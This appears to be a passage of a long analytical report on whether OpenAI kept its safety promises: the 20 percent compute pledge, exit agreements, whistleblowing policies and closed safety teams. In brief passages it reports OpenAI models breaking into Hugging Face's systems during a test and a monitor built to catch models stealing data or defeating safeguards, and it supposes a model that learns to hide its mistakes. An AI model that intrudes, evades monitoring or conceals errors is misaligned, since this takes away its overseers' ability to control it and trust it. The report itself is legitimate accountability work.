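This evidence is fairly strong but has limits. Most of the sources are anonymous, they belonged to or sympathised with a team that lost an internal contest for resources, and some may have spoken to both publications, so they can't be counted as ten independent witnesses. But Kahn's sources feared losing their jobs or vested equity by talking, and OpenAI could refute them by publishing its allocation records.

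Leike told *The New Yorker* that the pledge had been "a pretty effective retention tool". The article valued the promised compute at potentially more than a billion dollars, which would be a strong reason for an alignment researcher to stay. Mowshowitz is mostly angry that companies offer something unprompted, let people make decisions because of it, and then call it unrealistic when someone asks for it. His objection holds whichever schedule OpenAI had in mind, because staff who stayed for the promised compute could not have known that it might mean 1 percent.

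### Which readings the reports contradict

The team existed from July 2023 to May 2024, so only the table's 2023 and 2024 columns apply. Both reports contradict the idea that OpenAI gave the team a fifth of its 2023 compute every year. Under that arrangement, the team's share in the example would have been 20 percent in 2023 and 10 percent in 2024, roughly ten times what *The New Yorker*'s sources described. The reports also rule out the possibility that the team received a fifth of all capacity, including new chips.

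The reading of 5 units a year is harder to rule out. Kahn's sources said the team got nothing close to 20 percent, which is consistent with 5 percent. *The New Yorker*'s figure is lower than the 5 and 2.5 percent in the table, but OpenAI's real growth rate might explain some of the gap. If the hypothetical company's capacity had grown to two and a half times its size in 2024 instead of doubling, 5 units would have been 2 percent of the total.

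OpenAI could still argue that it has not broken the literal promise. The four years do not end until July 2027, so neither report rules out a schedule that leaves most of the compute for the final year. A share of 1 to 2 percent fits the start of such a schedule quite well. Other teams' work on aligning superintelligence would also count towards the pledge, and the two reports measured only the Superalignment team's compute.

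OpenAI more likely announced the number without deciding how to provide the compute. If it had planned to deliver the compute late, it could have told the team so when the team asked for more, and Murati would have had no reason to call the commitment unrealistic. OpenAI also closed the team in its first year, long before any large final delivery was due.

### How the promise changed in 2024

On 22 July 2024 Brian Schatz and four other senators sent Altman a list of questions about safety and employment practices. Their first question was whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to AI safety research (U.S. Senate, 2024). If so, they wanted to know what steps it was taking, and if not, what the actual percentage was.

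The senators cited both the original announcement and Kahn's report, but their wording made the question easier to answer than it should have been. They asked about AI safety in general, although the pledge was about superintelligence, and they did not mention compute secured by July 2023. They also asked for the actual share only if OpenAI answered no, so the company could avoid giving a figure by answering yes.

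Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July. According to BNN Bloomberg (2024), OpenAI said it would continue to uphold its promise to allocate 20 percent of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years. In its letter, the company added that it had always intended the commitment to cover safety efforts across the company, not just one team.

Altman gave the same account on X the next day. His post, which Dataconomy (2024) reproduced, used the words "as we said last july" to introduce a promise of "at least 20% of the computing resources" for safety work throughout OpenAI. VentureBeat linked the post to the senators' letter and reported a commitment of at least 20 percent of OpenAI's compute, again without mentioning a 2023 baseline.

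| | Announcement, July 2023 | Kwon's letter, July 2024 | Altman's post, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much | 20 percent | At least 20 percent | At least 20 percent |
| Of what | Compute secured by July 2023 | Compute OpenAI "had secured" | "The computing resources" |
| For what | Aligning superintelligence | AI safety across the company | Safety efforts across the company |
| By when | Within four years | Over several years | No date |

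OpenAI had a point that it had not promised all 20 percent to one team, since Leike and Sutskever wrote in the announcement that they expected many teams to contribute. But the announcement doesn't support the change in purpose from aligning superintelligence to safety efforts in general. They described work on current models as an addition to the new effort, while Altman's wording allowed that work to count towards the 20 percent.

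Suppose a company uses 2 of its 100 units of compute on aligning superintelligence and 20 on making its current products safer, such as by filtering harmful requests and testing new releases. It would be 18 units short if it had promised 20 for superintelligence alignment, but if the promise was 20 for safety in general, its current 22 would already exceed the target without any compute being reallocated.

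There is a reasonable case for a broad safety budget, because current models can cause harm and some of what companies learn from them may help with later ones. OpenAI could have made that case openly and announced a new commitment, but Kwon and Altman presented the broader promise as what the company had meant all along.

A broad definition also makes the number easier to inflate, because much safety work improves the product as well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) calls this method key to training the early AI assistants and cites it as an example of how closely progress in alignment has been tied to general progress in AI. A company could defend counting all, half or none of that training as safety, so a published percentage would mean little without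 a list of what it covers.

### Compute figures from 2026

OpenAI published a different 20 percent figure on 18 August 2026, after its models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that watches its models for unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. It estimates that the system needs computing power equal to roughly 20 percent of "the inference compute being monitored", meaning the computing power used to run the models rather than train them.

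The 20% figure for monitoring has little to do with the 2023 pledge beyond the number. If the monitored work used 10 of a company's 100 units of compute, monitoring it would take about 2 more units. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* pointed out that OpenAI did not say what share of its total compute it monitored. Nobody outside the company can therefore do this calculation with real figures. The compute needed for monitoring also varied a lot between kinds of training and testing.

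Monitoring is closer to the Superalignment team's concerns than filtering harmful requests is, because it is meant to catch models acting against their developers' wishes. It would clearly count as a safety effort under Altman's wording from 2024. But running a safeguard for existing models is not the same as researching how to control much smarter ones. OpenAI has since extended the monitoring, which by 18 November covered frontier models across most of its internal and external deployment settings, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). That presumably raised the total cost, unless the system had become cheaper to run.

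OpenAI was less exact about alignment research itself. In the August post, the company said it was continuing to "invest aggressively" in this research. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that the company invests heavily in a range of alignment methods, but he gave no compute figure.

OpenAI tracks where its chips go. In September it published measurements of how it had reallocated GPUs after tightening security around its Astra models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reported that the allocation to Astra-class models fell 59.2 percent in a week, while the allocation to other models rose 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the loss. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the GPUs in the workloads OpenAI analysed. OpenAI sorted the figures by model rather than purpose,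 so they do not show how much went to safety. But they make it harder to argue that the company could not measure that share, at least under a stated definition.

OpenAI's total computing power can now also be roughly estimated. The company has disclosed the electric power capacity of its data centres, which the research group Epoch AI converts to the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. A fifth of that would be 340,000 chips, and 1 to 2 percent would be 17,000 to 34,000. But this estimate is for a much later date than July 2023, so it can't be used as the baseline for the original pledge.

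OpenAI has made at least one safety commitment that is much easier to check than its compute pledge. In February 2026 it said it would give $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund that the UK's AI Security Institute created, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. The amount is specific, and the recipient can say whether the money arrived. It is less than 1 percent of the value of the compute pledge, which *The New Yorker* put at a billion dollars.

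Without a compute figure, outsiders have to rely on substitutes such as headcount. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, used a rough estimate of staff numbers to argue that AI companies invest very little in safety compared with making their systems more powerful. But headcount is a poor measure of compute. The Superalignment team had about 25 members when OpenAI closed it, and no one could have inferred from that number alone that the team's requests for chips were being refused.

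People with access inside the company could better check whether OpenAI kept its 2023 pledge. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would carry out assessments there. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, these cover model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. Checking the pledge would instead require access to the compute budget, including the records from July 2023.

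## What did companies change about departing employees' right to speak?

In May 2024 OpenAI released most of its former employees from a promise never to criticise it and took that promise out of its standard exit papers. That summer Anthropic acknowledged using similar clauses and said it was removing them. These commitments were easier to check than OpenAI's compute pledge, because former employees could see whether the company had released them.

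A right to criticise is narrower than it may seem. Suppose an engineer learns that her company released a model before finishing its safety tests. If she hasn't signed a non-disparagement clause, she can publicly call the company careless, but a confidentiality agreement may still stop her from explaining how she knows. If she is also protected against retaliation, the company isn't allowed to dismiss her or withhold her shares for reporting the unfinished tests to a regulator. Even then, the company doesn't have to finish the tests unless it has a duty to act on her concern.

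### How OpenAI's exit papers worked

Vox (2024) revealed OpenAI's exit agreement on 17 May, the same Friday that Leike explained his resignation. In the main passage, which the programmer Simon Willison (2024) copied to his blog, Vox's reporter wrote that the agreement forbade former employees from ever criticising OpenAI, and that even acknowledging the agreement existed would violate it.

OpenAI could pressure departing employees through their equity, which often makes up most of their expected pay and vests over time. When they left, OpenAI sent them a letter requiring them to sign a release of claims within 60 days if they wanted to keep their vested equity. Vox explained in a second report on 22 May that employees tend to assume nobody can take back vested equity, just as a company wouldn't reclaim salary it had already paid.

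A release of claims is mainly a promise not to sue. OpenAI's also restricted what departing employees could say, according to contract excerpts in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post by people trying to find out who had signed. Employees who signed agreed not to make disparaging statements "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", to keep the terms secret "now and forever", and to accept liability for all damages OpenAI might incur if they broke the agreement.

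In two cases that Vox reviewed, departing employees had seven days to sign before the papers expired. When one employee asked for another week, a company representative insisted on the deadline. Another employee asked for two more weeks, and a representative replied that refusing to sign "could impact your equity" and that the company was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

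Most people signed. When one person refused and sought legal advice, OpenAI instead warned him that without a signature he could not take part in future tender offers, the occasional events at which a private company lets people sell their shares. He would still own his equity but might have no way to sell it. Kokotajlo also refused to sign and said he had given up his equity so that the agreement would not bind him, Fortune (2024) reported.

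A court might not have enforced the agreement. In a contract, each side normally gives the other something of value (consideration), but OpenAI offered only equity the employee had already earned in return for lifelong silence. Beth Barnes, who signed when she left OpenAI and went on to lead research at METR, wrote in a comment on the *Canaries* post that, according to recent legal advice, the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. But a former employee could have confirmed this only by criticising OpenAI and risking a lawsuit.

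### What Altman said he knew

In OpenAI's first response, a spokesperson told Vox that the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity for refusing to sign. Sources close to the company thought this was a new policy. When Vox asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

Altman posted an apology on 18 May, the day he and Brockman published their joint statement about Leike. He confirmed that earlier exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He said OpenAI had never used it, should never have had it in any document, and would not take equity from people who refused to sign. He called this one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running the company, and wrote that he had not known about the provision but should have. He said OpenAI was already changing the papers, and invited worried former employees to contact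 him.

The chief executive's invitation to contact him was a poor remedy for people who were afraid of the company, because they would have had to approach him about an agreement they had promised not to mention.

Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote in a leaked message to staff, obtained by Vox, that the provision dated from 2019. He said the team had noticed it about a month earlier, and wrote, "The fact that it went this long before the catch is on me."

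Vox then published company documents that the executives had signed. Kwon and Diane Yoon, the vice president of people, had signed a separation letter containing the 60-day demand. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. Altman's signature appears three times on the incorporation documents, dated 10 April 2023, of the company that handles OpenAI's equity. Under those documents, a former employee who doesn't sign a release within 60 days loses their vested equity. The documents also let the company reduce the equity of anyone it dismisses to zero, and decide who may take part in tender offers.

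Gizmodo concluded that the documents suggest Altman did know. They show that he approved the provision, but he may not have read it, since chief executives sign many long legal documents prepared by their lawyers. The evidence against Kwon's account is stronger, because the letter he signed was written to departing employees and stated the threat plainly. It is hard to see how he could have overlooked it. OpenAI did not answer Vox's question about whether Altman's signature contradicted his statement, and Kwon responded with a general apology for the distress the company had caused.

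Altman's claim that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity may well be true, but it doesn't show that the provision was harmless. If nearly everyone signed for fear of losing their equity, OpenAI would rarely have had to take it back. The claim could also be true even if OpenAI had barred someone from selling their shares, since that person would still hold them.

### Who could check the repair

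Altman and other executives answered employees' questions about the contract at a staff meeting on Wednesday 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed the contract, NBC Los Angeles reported. OpenAI also announced that it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard papers and releasing former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise the employee.

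| Promise | Who could check it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Not to cancel vested equity when someone refuses to sign | Anyone who had refused | OpenAI confirmed it in writing to former employees |
| To remove the clause from standard exit papers | The next people to leave | OpenAI said on 23 May that it had done so |
| To release former employees, except from mutual clauses | Each former employee | Some confirmed their release in public; most said nothing |
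| To tell former employees | Each former employee | Emails went out, with differing wording |
| To let people sell equity whether or not they had signed | Anyone shut out of a sale | OpenAI made no clear promise |

The release does well on the promise test. It bound OpenAI, covered everyone outside a stated exception, and took effect within days. OpenAI set no penalty for breaking the promise, but a former employee it later sued could show the court the notice. Former employees could also check the promise without the company's help, because they had both the old agreement and the new email.

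OpenAI's release of former employees from non-disparagement clauses was harder for outsiders to check. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that it covered "a majority" of past employees, which leaves an unknown number under mutual clauses. These people were presumably senior enough to negotiate their own terms, and their criticism might have been especially informative.

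The *Canaries* post tried to find out more by inviting former OpenAI employees who were free of the clause to say so, which would make the silence of others more noticeable. It was named after a practice of some internet companies, which post a notice that they have never received a secret government demand for data and take it down if one arrives. The post estimated that more than 500 people might have signed agreements with the clause, and only five had publicly reported their release. Its list of former staff included people who now evaluated or regulated AI for the American and British governments.

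Those five are weak evidence that OpenAI withheld the release from the rest. Most people who left after 2019 seem to have received the email, while some who left earlier had to ask. One former employee commented on the post that the email had released him from his promise not to criticise OpenAI, but apparently not from his promise to keep the agreement secret. He told nobody about his release until he had written to the company and got permission.

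The emails also differed in legal force. In one version, OpenAI wrote that it "is releasing you" from the clause. In another, it wrote only that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, an intention it could later change. Barnes pointed out that the original agreement required both sides to sign any change, so she was unsure how much legal force an email had.

OpenAI was vaguest about selling shares. When Vox asked whether it would exclude former employees from tender offers, a spokesperson replied that they had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", and that "we don't expect that to change". That would reassure someone who had joined a competitor, but the spokesperson did not address whether former employees could sell without signing, which was what the man OpenAI had threatened wanted to know.

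Former employees have since criticised OpenAI openly. In April 2025, according to Fortune (2025), twelve of them asked a federal judge to hear their view that the company had abandoned its nonprofit roots. Coxon still held OpenAI equity when he attacked the company in September 2026. Some of these people might have spoken out anyway, as Kokotajlo did, but they no longer had to consider the standard exit clause when deciding what to say.

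The clause may also have mattered less than the publicity suggested. Barnes wrote that fear of financial penalties had never influenced her decisions. She thought confidentiality agreements did more to deter people from speaking, because they cover anything an employee has seen inside the company. People also worried that a company would stop collaborating with them or make life harder for their colleagues, and many researchers wanted to be neutral experts rather than campaigners. OpenAI's release addressed none of these pressures.

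### The Right to Warn letter

Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies asked for much more in an open letter on 4 June 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo, Wainwright and William Saunders, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. The four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. Three prominent AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

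The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems but have only weak obligations to tell governments. Confidentiality agreements kept employees from telling the public, so they could raise concerns only with the companies that might be at fault. Ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough, they wrote, because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. In the example of the engineer, skipping the safety tests might be reckless but legal.

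They made four requests of all advanced AI companies. OpenAI had already acted on part of the first by releasing its former employees, and it later described its other measures in a statement on its policy for raising concerns. The table compares the requests with what OpenAI did before and after the letter.

| Request | What OpenAI did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No ban on risk-related criticism, and no retaliation through vested benefits | Dropped its standard clause and promised not to cancel equity, but kept mutual clauses and gave no firm promise on share sales | Partly answered |
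| A verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation | Opened an anonymous reporting line for employees in April 2024 | Partly answered |
| A culture of open criticism, with freedom to raise concerns with the public, the board, regulators or an independent organisation, while protecting trade secrets | Prohibited retaliation for raising issues and recognised the right to report to government agencies | Partly answered |
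| No retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed | No stated commitment | Unanswered |

In OpenAI's immediate reply, a spokesperson told *The New York Times* that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest A.I. systems", as Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported. The reply did not directly address any of the requests.

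The fourth request is the most demanding, and a company could reasonably worry about it. An employee who decides that internal processes have failed may be mistaken, and publishing the details of a safeguard could help someone get around it. Colleagues might also be less frank in meetings if they thought their words could appear in a newspaper. To limit these risks, the signatories agreed that people should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and should first use an anonymous process once an adequate one exists. Until then, they wanted people to keep the freedom to go straight to the public.

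The request is easier to judge using the definitions Saunders gave in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. He defined trade secrets as information about how AI and software systems work that would help another organisation copy them and make the company lose its competitive advantage. Confidential information is broader and includes internal discussions and details of safety systems that give no such advantage. The engineer could therefore reveal that her company had skipped its tests without revealing how to build the model. Cases would be harder when the evidence of danger also describes how the model works.

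Platformer noted that the letter came with little evidence of wrongdoing. Kokotajlo's one specific complaint in the accompanying *New York Times* article was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer also suggested that the signatories' agreements may have prevented them from saying more. An outsider can't tell whether someone is withholding a serious charge or has none to make, which is a good reason to support an independent body that could hear such charges in confidence.

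### The complaint to the securities regulator

Whistleblowers raised a separate problem with OpenAI's contracts in a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. The press learned of the complaint in July 2024 through a letter the whistleblowers had sent to the SEC's chair. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* dated the letter 1 July and described its writers as "one or more" anonymous people.

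According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, the letter alleged that OpenAI's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements could have penalised workers who took concerns to federal regulators. It also alleged that workers had to waive their right to whistleblower compensation, which the government can pay to people who report violations.

OpenAI's release in May did not clearly cover disclosures to investigators. A former employee could be free to call the company reckless on X and still believe that a confidentiality clause stopped them from giving documents to an investigator. Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024) reported that the whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's earlier agreements and review what the company was now doing about them. Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August that he was concerned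 the agreements might be stifling legally protected disclosures.

In its statement on its policy for raising concerns, OpenAI addresses the central allegation by saying that employees have the right to report to government agencies, and it lists the SEC, two federal employment agencies and California's attorney general. This should make it harder for OpenAI to claim that an employee broke a contract by going to one of them. The statement doesn't settle whether the earlier agreements broke the law.

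### Anthropic's clauses

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that summer that his company had also used non-disparagement agreements. He was replying on the forum LessWrong to a claim that Anthropic had asked at least one employee to sign one and keep it secret. He wrote that the company had included such terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said it had since decided that this routine use conflicted with its mission, and had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since 1 June.

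McCandlish said Anthropic had never tied these agreements to vested equity. This difference from OpenAI is important because severance is usually extra money offered to someone who is leaving, often after a dismissal or layoff. A person who turns it down loses a payment they had not yet earned, whereas OpenAI's employees risked losing most of what they had been paid. But a secret agreement can mislead the public in either case.

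McCandlish also promised that anyone who had signed an agreement could now say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce it against people who raised safety concerns about the company. He expressed regret that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. A former employee replied that theirs had explicitly forbidden them to discuss it. McCandlish then added that he was not claiming Anthropic had never offered a confidential agreement of this kind, and the company released the former employee from the whole agreement.

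Former employees could check Anthropic's commitments in much the same way as OpenAI's, but Anthropic's were narrower. McCandlish promised not to enforce old agreements against people who raised safety concerns, while OpenAI released most people from the whole clause. Under Anthropic's terms, a former employee who objected to advertising or a military contract would have to guess whether the company considered that a safety concern. Like OpenAI, Anthropic said it would continue to honour mutual agreements.

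McCandlish also pointed to an anonymous line through which employees could report that Anthropic was not complying with its Responsible Scaling Policy. Another employee explained how it worked. Staff used an outside company's website, which they could reach from a personal device or after leaving. Reports went by default to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then McCandlish. Staff could instead report to the board, where Daniela Amodei, another co-founder and the sister of chief executive Dario Amodei, was the director responsible. The line protected the reporter's identity fairly well, but it left Anthropic's founders to judge whether the company had broken its own rules. The employee said he would suggest letting staff choose another board member to receive their reports.

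### Which companies publish a whistleblowing policy

A whistleblowing policy sets out how employees can report a concern, what protection they have and what happens to the report. OpenAI published its policy after the controversy over its exit papers. The October 2024 version opens with the assurance that employees should be able to raise concerns "without fear of reprisal" (OpenAI, 2024). It then gives staff a responsibility to speak up if they suspect or observe misconduct, but this duty does not itself require the company to fix what they find.

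OpenAI has since expanded the policy, which now has separate sections on misconduct and AI safety concerns, and on how the company handles reports of each. The separation is useful because a safety concern need not involve misconduct. An engineer's managers may have followed every rule the company had, and the rules may have been too weak. A written procedure gives her something to cite if nobody looks into her report. But a company can follow its procedure, investigate her concern about a model and release it anyway.

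The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which campaigns for better protection of insiders, called the new version "the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies" in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). AIWI had evaluated the 2024 version with outside experts and sent OpenAI its findings, so it knew the policy well but was also partly judging how well OpenAI had taken its advice. The comparison was also not very demanding, since AIWI described OpenAI elsewhere as the only AI company to have published its policy.

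The other companies revealed less when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, surveyed them in 2025. Anthropic and xAI said they had policies but kept them private, according to the institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025). The Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer. Anthropic did publish a description of three channels for reporting safety concerns. According to *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), also from the institute, Anthropic told it whom the policy covers, how the company protects confidentiality and victims of retaliation, and what protection it gives people who report outside the company.

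Anthropic's policy may be as good as OpenAI's, or better, but a summary can leave out the exceptions, which often determine whether an employee is protected. Publishing the full policy also helps people deciding whether to take a job, since they can read the terms before they have equity to lose. AIWI says it has evidence that many employees at AI companies don't know, understand or trust their own company's policy, so they may not use even a good one.

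A public policy also lets outsiders compare a company's conduct with its stated rules. Anyone can read OpenAI's ban on retaliation and ask whether the company broke it by dismissing the three safety researchers in 2026. The answer depends on why the company dismissed them. To learn that, outsiders would need evidence from someone independent who could see the company's records and question both sides.

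## What do companies promise when a safety team is closed?

Between May 2024 and February 2026, OpenAI closed three teams that worked on the risks or the purpose of advanced AI. Each time it moved the remaining staff to other teams, which implies that their work would continue there. This is much harder for outsiders to check than a promise about exit paperwork, because a former employee can read the email that releases her from a contract, but only people inside the company can see what a reassigned researcher works on.

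| | Superalignment | AGI Readiness | Mission Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | May 2024 | October 2024 | By February 2026 |
| Task | Research on controlling AI smarter than humans | Advice on whether OpenAI and the world could handle more capable AI | Promoting OpenAI's mission that AGI should benefit all of humanity |
| Size | About 25 people | Brundage gave no number | Seven people |
| Leaders | Leike and Sutskever resigned | Brundage resigned | Joshua Achiam became "chief futurist" and resigned in July 2026 |
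| Where the others went | Other research teams | The chief economist's group and various other teams | Other teams |

### Three teams with different tasks

OpenAI's Superalignment team did technical research. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, Altman set up Mission Alignment in September 2024 to promote the company's stated mission. Gizmodo wrote that Mission Alignment seemed to be Superalignment's successor, but the two teams had little in common. A company could close a team like Mission Alignment without losing any research on how to control its models.

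AGI Readiness worked on policy. Brundage's *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* credits this team and an earlier one he led with starting OpenAI's external red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave. It also credits them with driving the company's first several system cards, which describe a new model's tests and risks. In his last job at OpenAI, he advised executives and the board. He came to see OpenAI's readiness to manage increasingly capable AI as separate from the rest of the world's readiness, which includes its ability to regulate OpenAI.

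Brundage announced the team's closure in October 2024, while explaining why he was leaving after six years. He wanted more freedom to publish, less bias, and time for problems that affect the whole industry. He also thought he had already told executives and the board much of what they needed to hear. He thought neither OpenAI nor any other frontier company was ready for AGI, and he did not expect OpenAI's leaders to find that controversial. Leike had said he was concerned that the company was not on course to be ready. Brundage said only that this depended on many things, such as regulation and how the company's safety culture developed.

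He gave OpenAI little to rebut. He thought some limits on publishing were reasonable and had helped write the company's own, but they had become too restrictive for him. He encouraged others to work there. He also told colleagues that OpenAI had offered to support his new work, in a message reproduced in Obsolete's *End of an Era*.

Obsolete nevertheless suspected that Brundage was more frustrated than he let on. It quoted someone on X who reasoned that if Brundage had finished advising OpenAI's executives, he had probably found that they weren't listening. Obsolete also suggested that a departing safety researcher might keep criticism mild to avoid discouraging other careful people from joining. These are guesses, and Obsolete accepted that Brundage may have had few complaints. The best support for them is in his message, where he told colleagues that they had an obligation to speak up and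 that OpenAI would make bad decisions if they gave in to groupthink.

### Did the work continue?

Suppose a company closes a ten-person team that tests whether its models deceive users, and moves all ten people to other teams. The company can truthfully say that it has spread the team's members across the organisation, whether or not they keep testing. It loses little if they do, but the testing stops if their new managers ask them to make the chatbot more entertaining instead.

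To tell these outcomes apart, an outsider would need a list of the old team's projects, the person now responsible for each, and the staff and compute assigned to it. Published research would also help, but it appears late and may describe work the team finished before it closed.

The public description of what happened to Superalignment was general. Silicon Republic reported only that OpenAI had integrated the team across its research efforts. Kokotajlo later gave some evidence that part of the work survived, telling Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that some remaining members had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. He was a critic of the company with friends still working there, so he had no obvious reason to flatter it. But he did not say how many people he meant or whether they had more compute than before.

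Brundage was more specific about AGI Readiness. Its economic research group, led by Pamela Mishkin, had recently become a separate team and would now report to Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist. Outsiders therefore knew who was responsible for that work. The remaining staff would move to "other teams", which Brundage did not name. He was also working with Achiam to transfer some projects to Mission Alignment.

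A researcher who had worked closely with Brundage on tests for dangerous abilities, the governance of AI agents and other frontier policy questions resigned soon after the closure. In a farewell message to colleagues, the researcher wrote that they could not see a place to continue this kind of work inside OpenAI. One resignation can't show what happened to every project, but it is some evidence that not all of the work moved elsewhere in the company.

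OpenAI closed Mission Alignment about 16 months after Brundage's announcement. Any project he had handed to Achiam that was still running had to move again, and Achiam resigned that July. Someone trying to find out what happened to a readiness project from 2024 might have to trace it through two closures and the departures of both leaders.

None of these accounts lists projects with their new owners and budgets. Brundage did mention one unfinished paper, on "levels of AI", that he hoped to publish with OpenAI. If a company named a few such papers when it closed a team, outsiders could check a year later whether they had been published. This would be less useful for a team like Mission Alignment, because promoting a mission produces fewer results that an outsider could recognise.

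### How many safety staff left in 2024

Safety work can also shrink because people leave the company. In August 2024, Kokotajlo estimated that about 16 of OpenAI's roughly 30 AGI safety staff remained.

This count comes from one former employee who had left four months earlier, and it depends on whom he included. Goldman noted that OpenAI had other staff who focused on the safety of its current models. Including them would raise the total and, unless they were leaving just as fast, lower the proportion of departures.

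The names in Goldman's article partly corroborate Kokotajlo's estimate. She listed Leike, Sutskever and eight other researchers who had left, including the co-founder John Schulman. With Kokotajlo, that makes 11 of the about 14 departures his estimate implies, assuming he counted all 11 among his 30. Fourteen out of 30 is 47 percent, so Fortune's headline said "nearly half". Obsolete later wrongly cited the same report as saying that more than half had left.

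Fortune added OpenAI's reply the day after publishing the article. A spokesperson repeated, almost word for word, what OpenAI had said about its safety record in response to the Right to Warn letter. The spokesperson also agreed that rigorous debate about risk was crucial and said the company would continue to engage with governments and civil society. The spokesperson neither disputed Kokotajlo's number nor offered another, although OpenAI could have counted the staff itself.

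Kokotajlo suspected that the others had left because they shared his belief that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI but not ready for it, though he did not claim to know everyone's reasons. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on AGI's risks, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish. Two months later, Brundage made a similar but much milder complaint about publishing limits.

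The prominent AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun think the safety community exaggerates the danger to humanity, so they might see little harm in these departures. But Goldman also reported that AGI safety researchers had developed some of the most effective ways to control today's models, such as stopping them from writing malware. A company that loses these researchers may therefore lose useful expertise even if AGI is decades away.

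### Should safety researchers have their own team?

OpenAI argued openly for integration in July 2026, when it merged its safety and research organisations. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain would do his job until OpenAI found a permanent replacement.

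Chen justified the change by saying it was important to integrate safety work with the development of frontier models and give it "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches (Engadget, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, 2026).

Timing is a good argument for his position. Suppose a model learns during training to hide its mistakes. A safety researcher who works alongside the people training it might notice within days and persuade them to change the training data. A separate team that receives the finished model would find the fault much later, when the launch is close and a fix is expensive. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI gave its staff only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before launch, according to people familiar with the situation. Researchers who had worked on the model from the start would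 have depended less on those nine days.

Separating a safety team from the rest of a company can also damage relations between colleagues. Two weeks after Leike and Sutskever resigned, several AI safety experts told The Information that separating the Superalignment team might have been a mistake from the start, partly because it can create an "us-versus-them dynamic". Leike had said his team was "sailing against the wind". He blamed the company's priorities, but a team that feels it is working against everyone else may also have trouble persuading them.

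Critics object that safety researchers integrated into other teams have no protected budget and no leader whose main job is safety. If a product is running late, a manager can put the safety researcher to work on finishing it without telling anyone outside the group. A reader of Obsolete who had co-written an account of the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster compared OpenAI's changes with those at BP in the 1990s. The reader thought BP had cut so much redundancy for efficiency that nobody was left who could say no or warn senior managers. The comparison is loose, but the same thing could happen in any organisation that rewards people mainly for finishing on time.

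Integration can also keep disagreements away from senior executives. Fortune reported that Murati frequently had to settle arguments between safety-first researchers and the commercial team, so those arguments did reach her. Since the 2026 merger, Glaese has been able to settle a conflict between research and safety by herself, before Chen or the board hears of it. She was already head of alignment, according to Gizmodo, so she may well choose caution. But the outcome then depends heavily on one person's judgement and on how much her managers reward her for safety.

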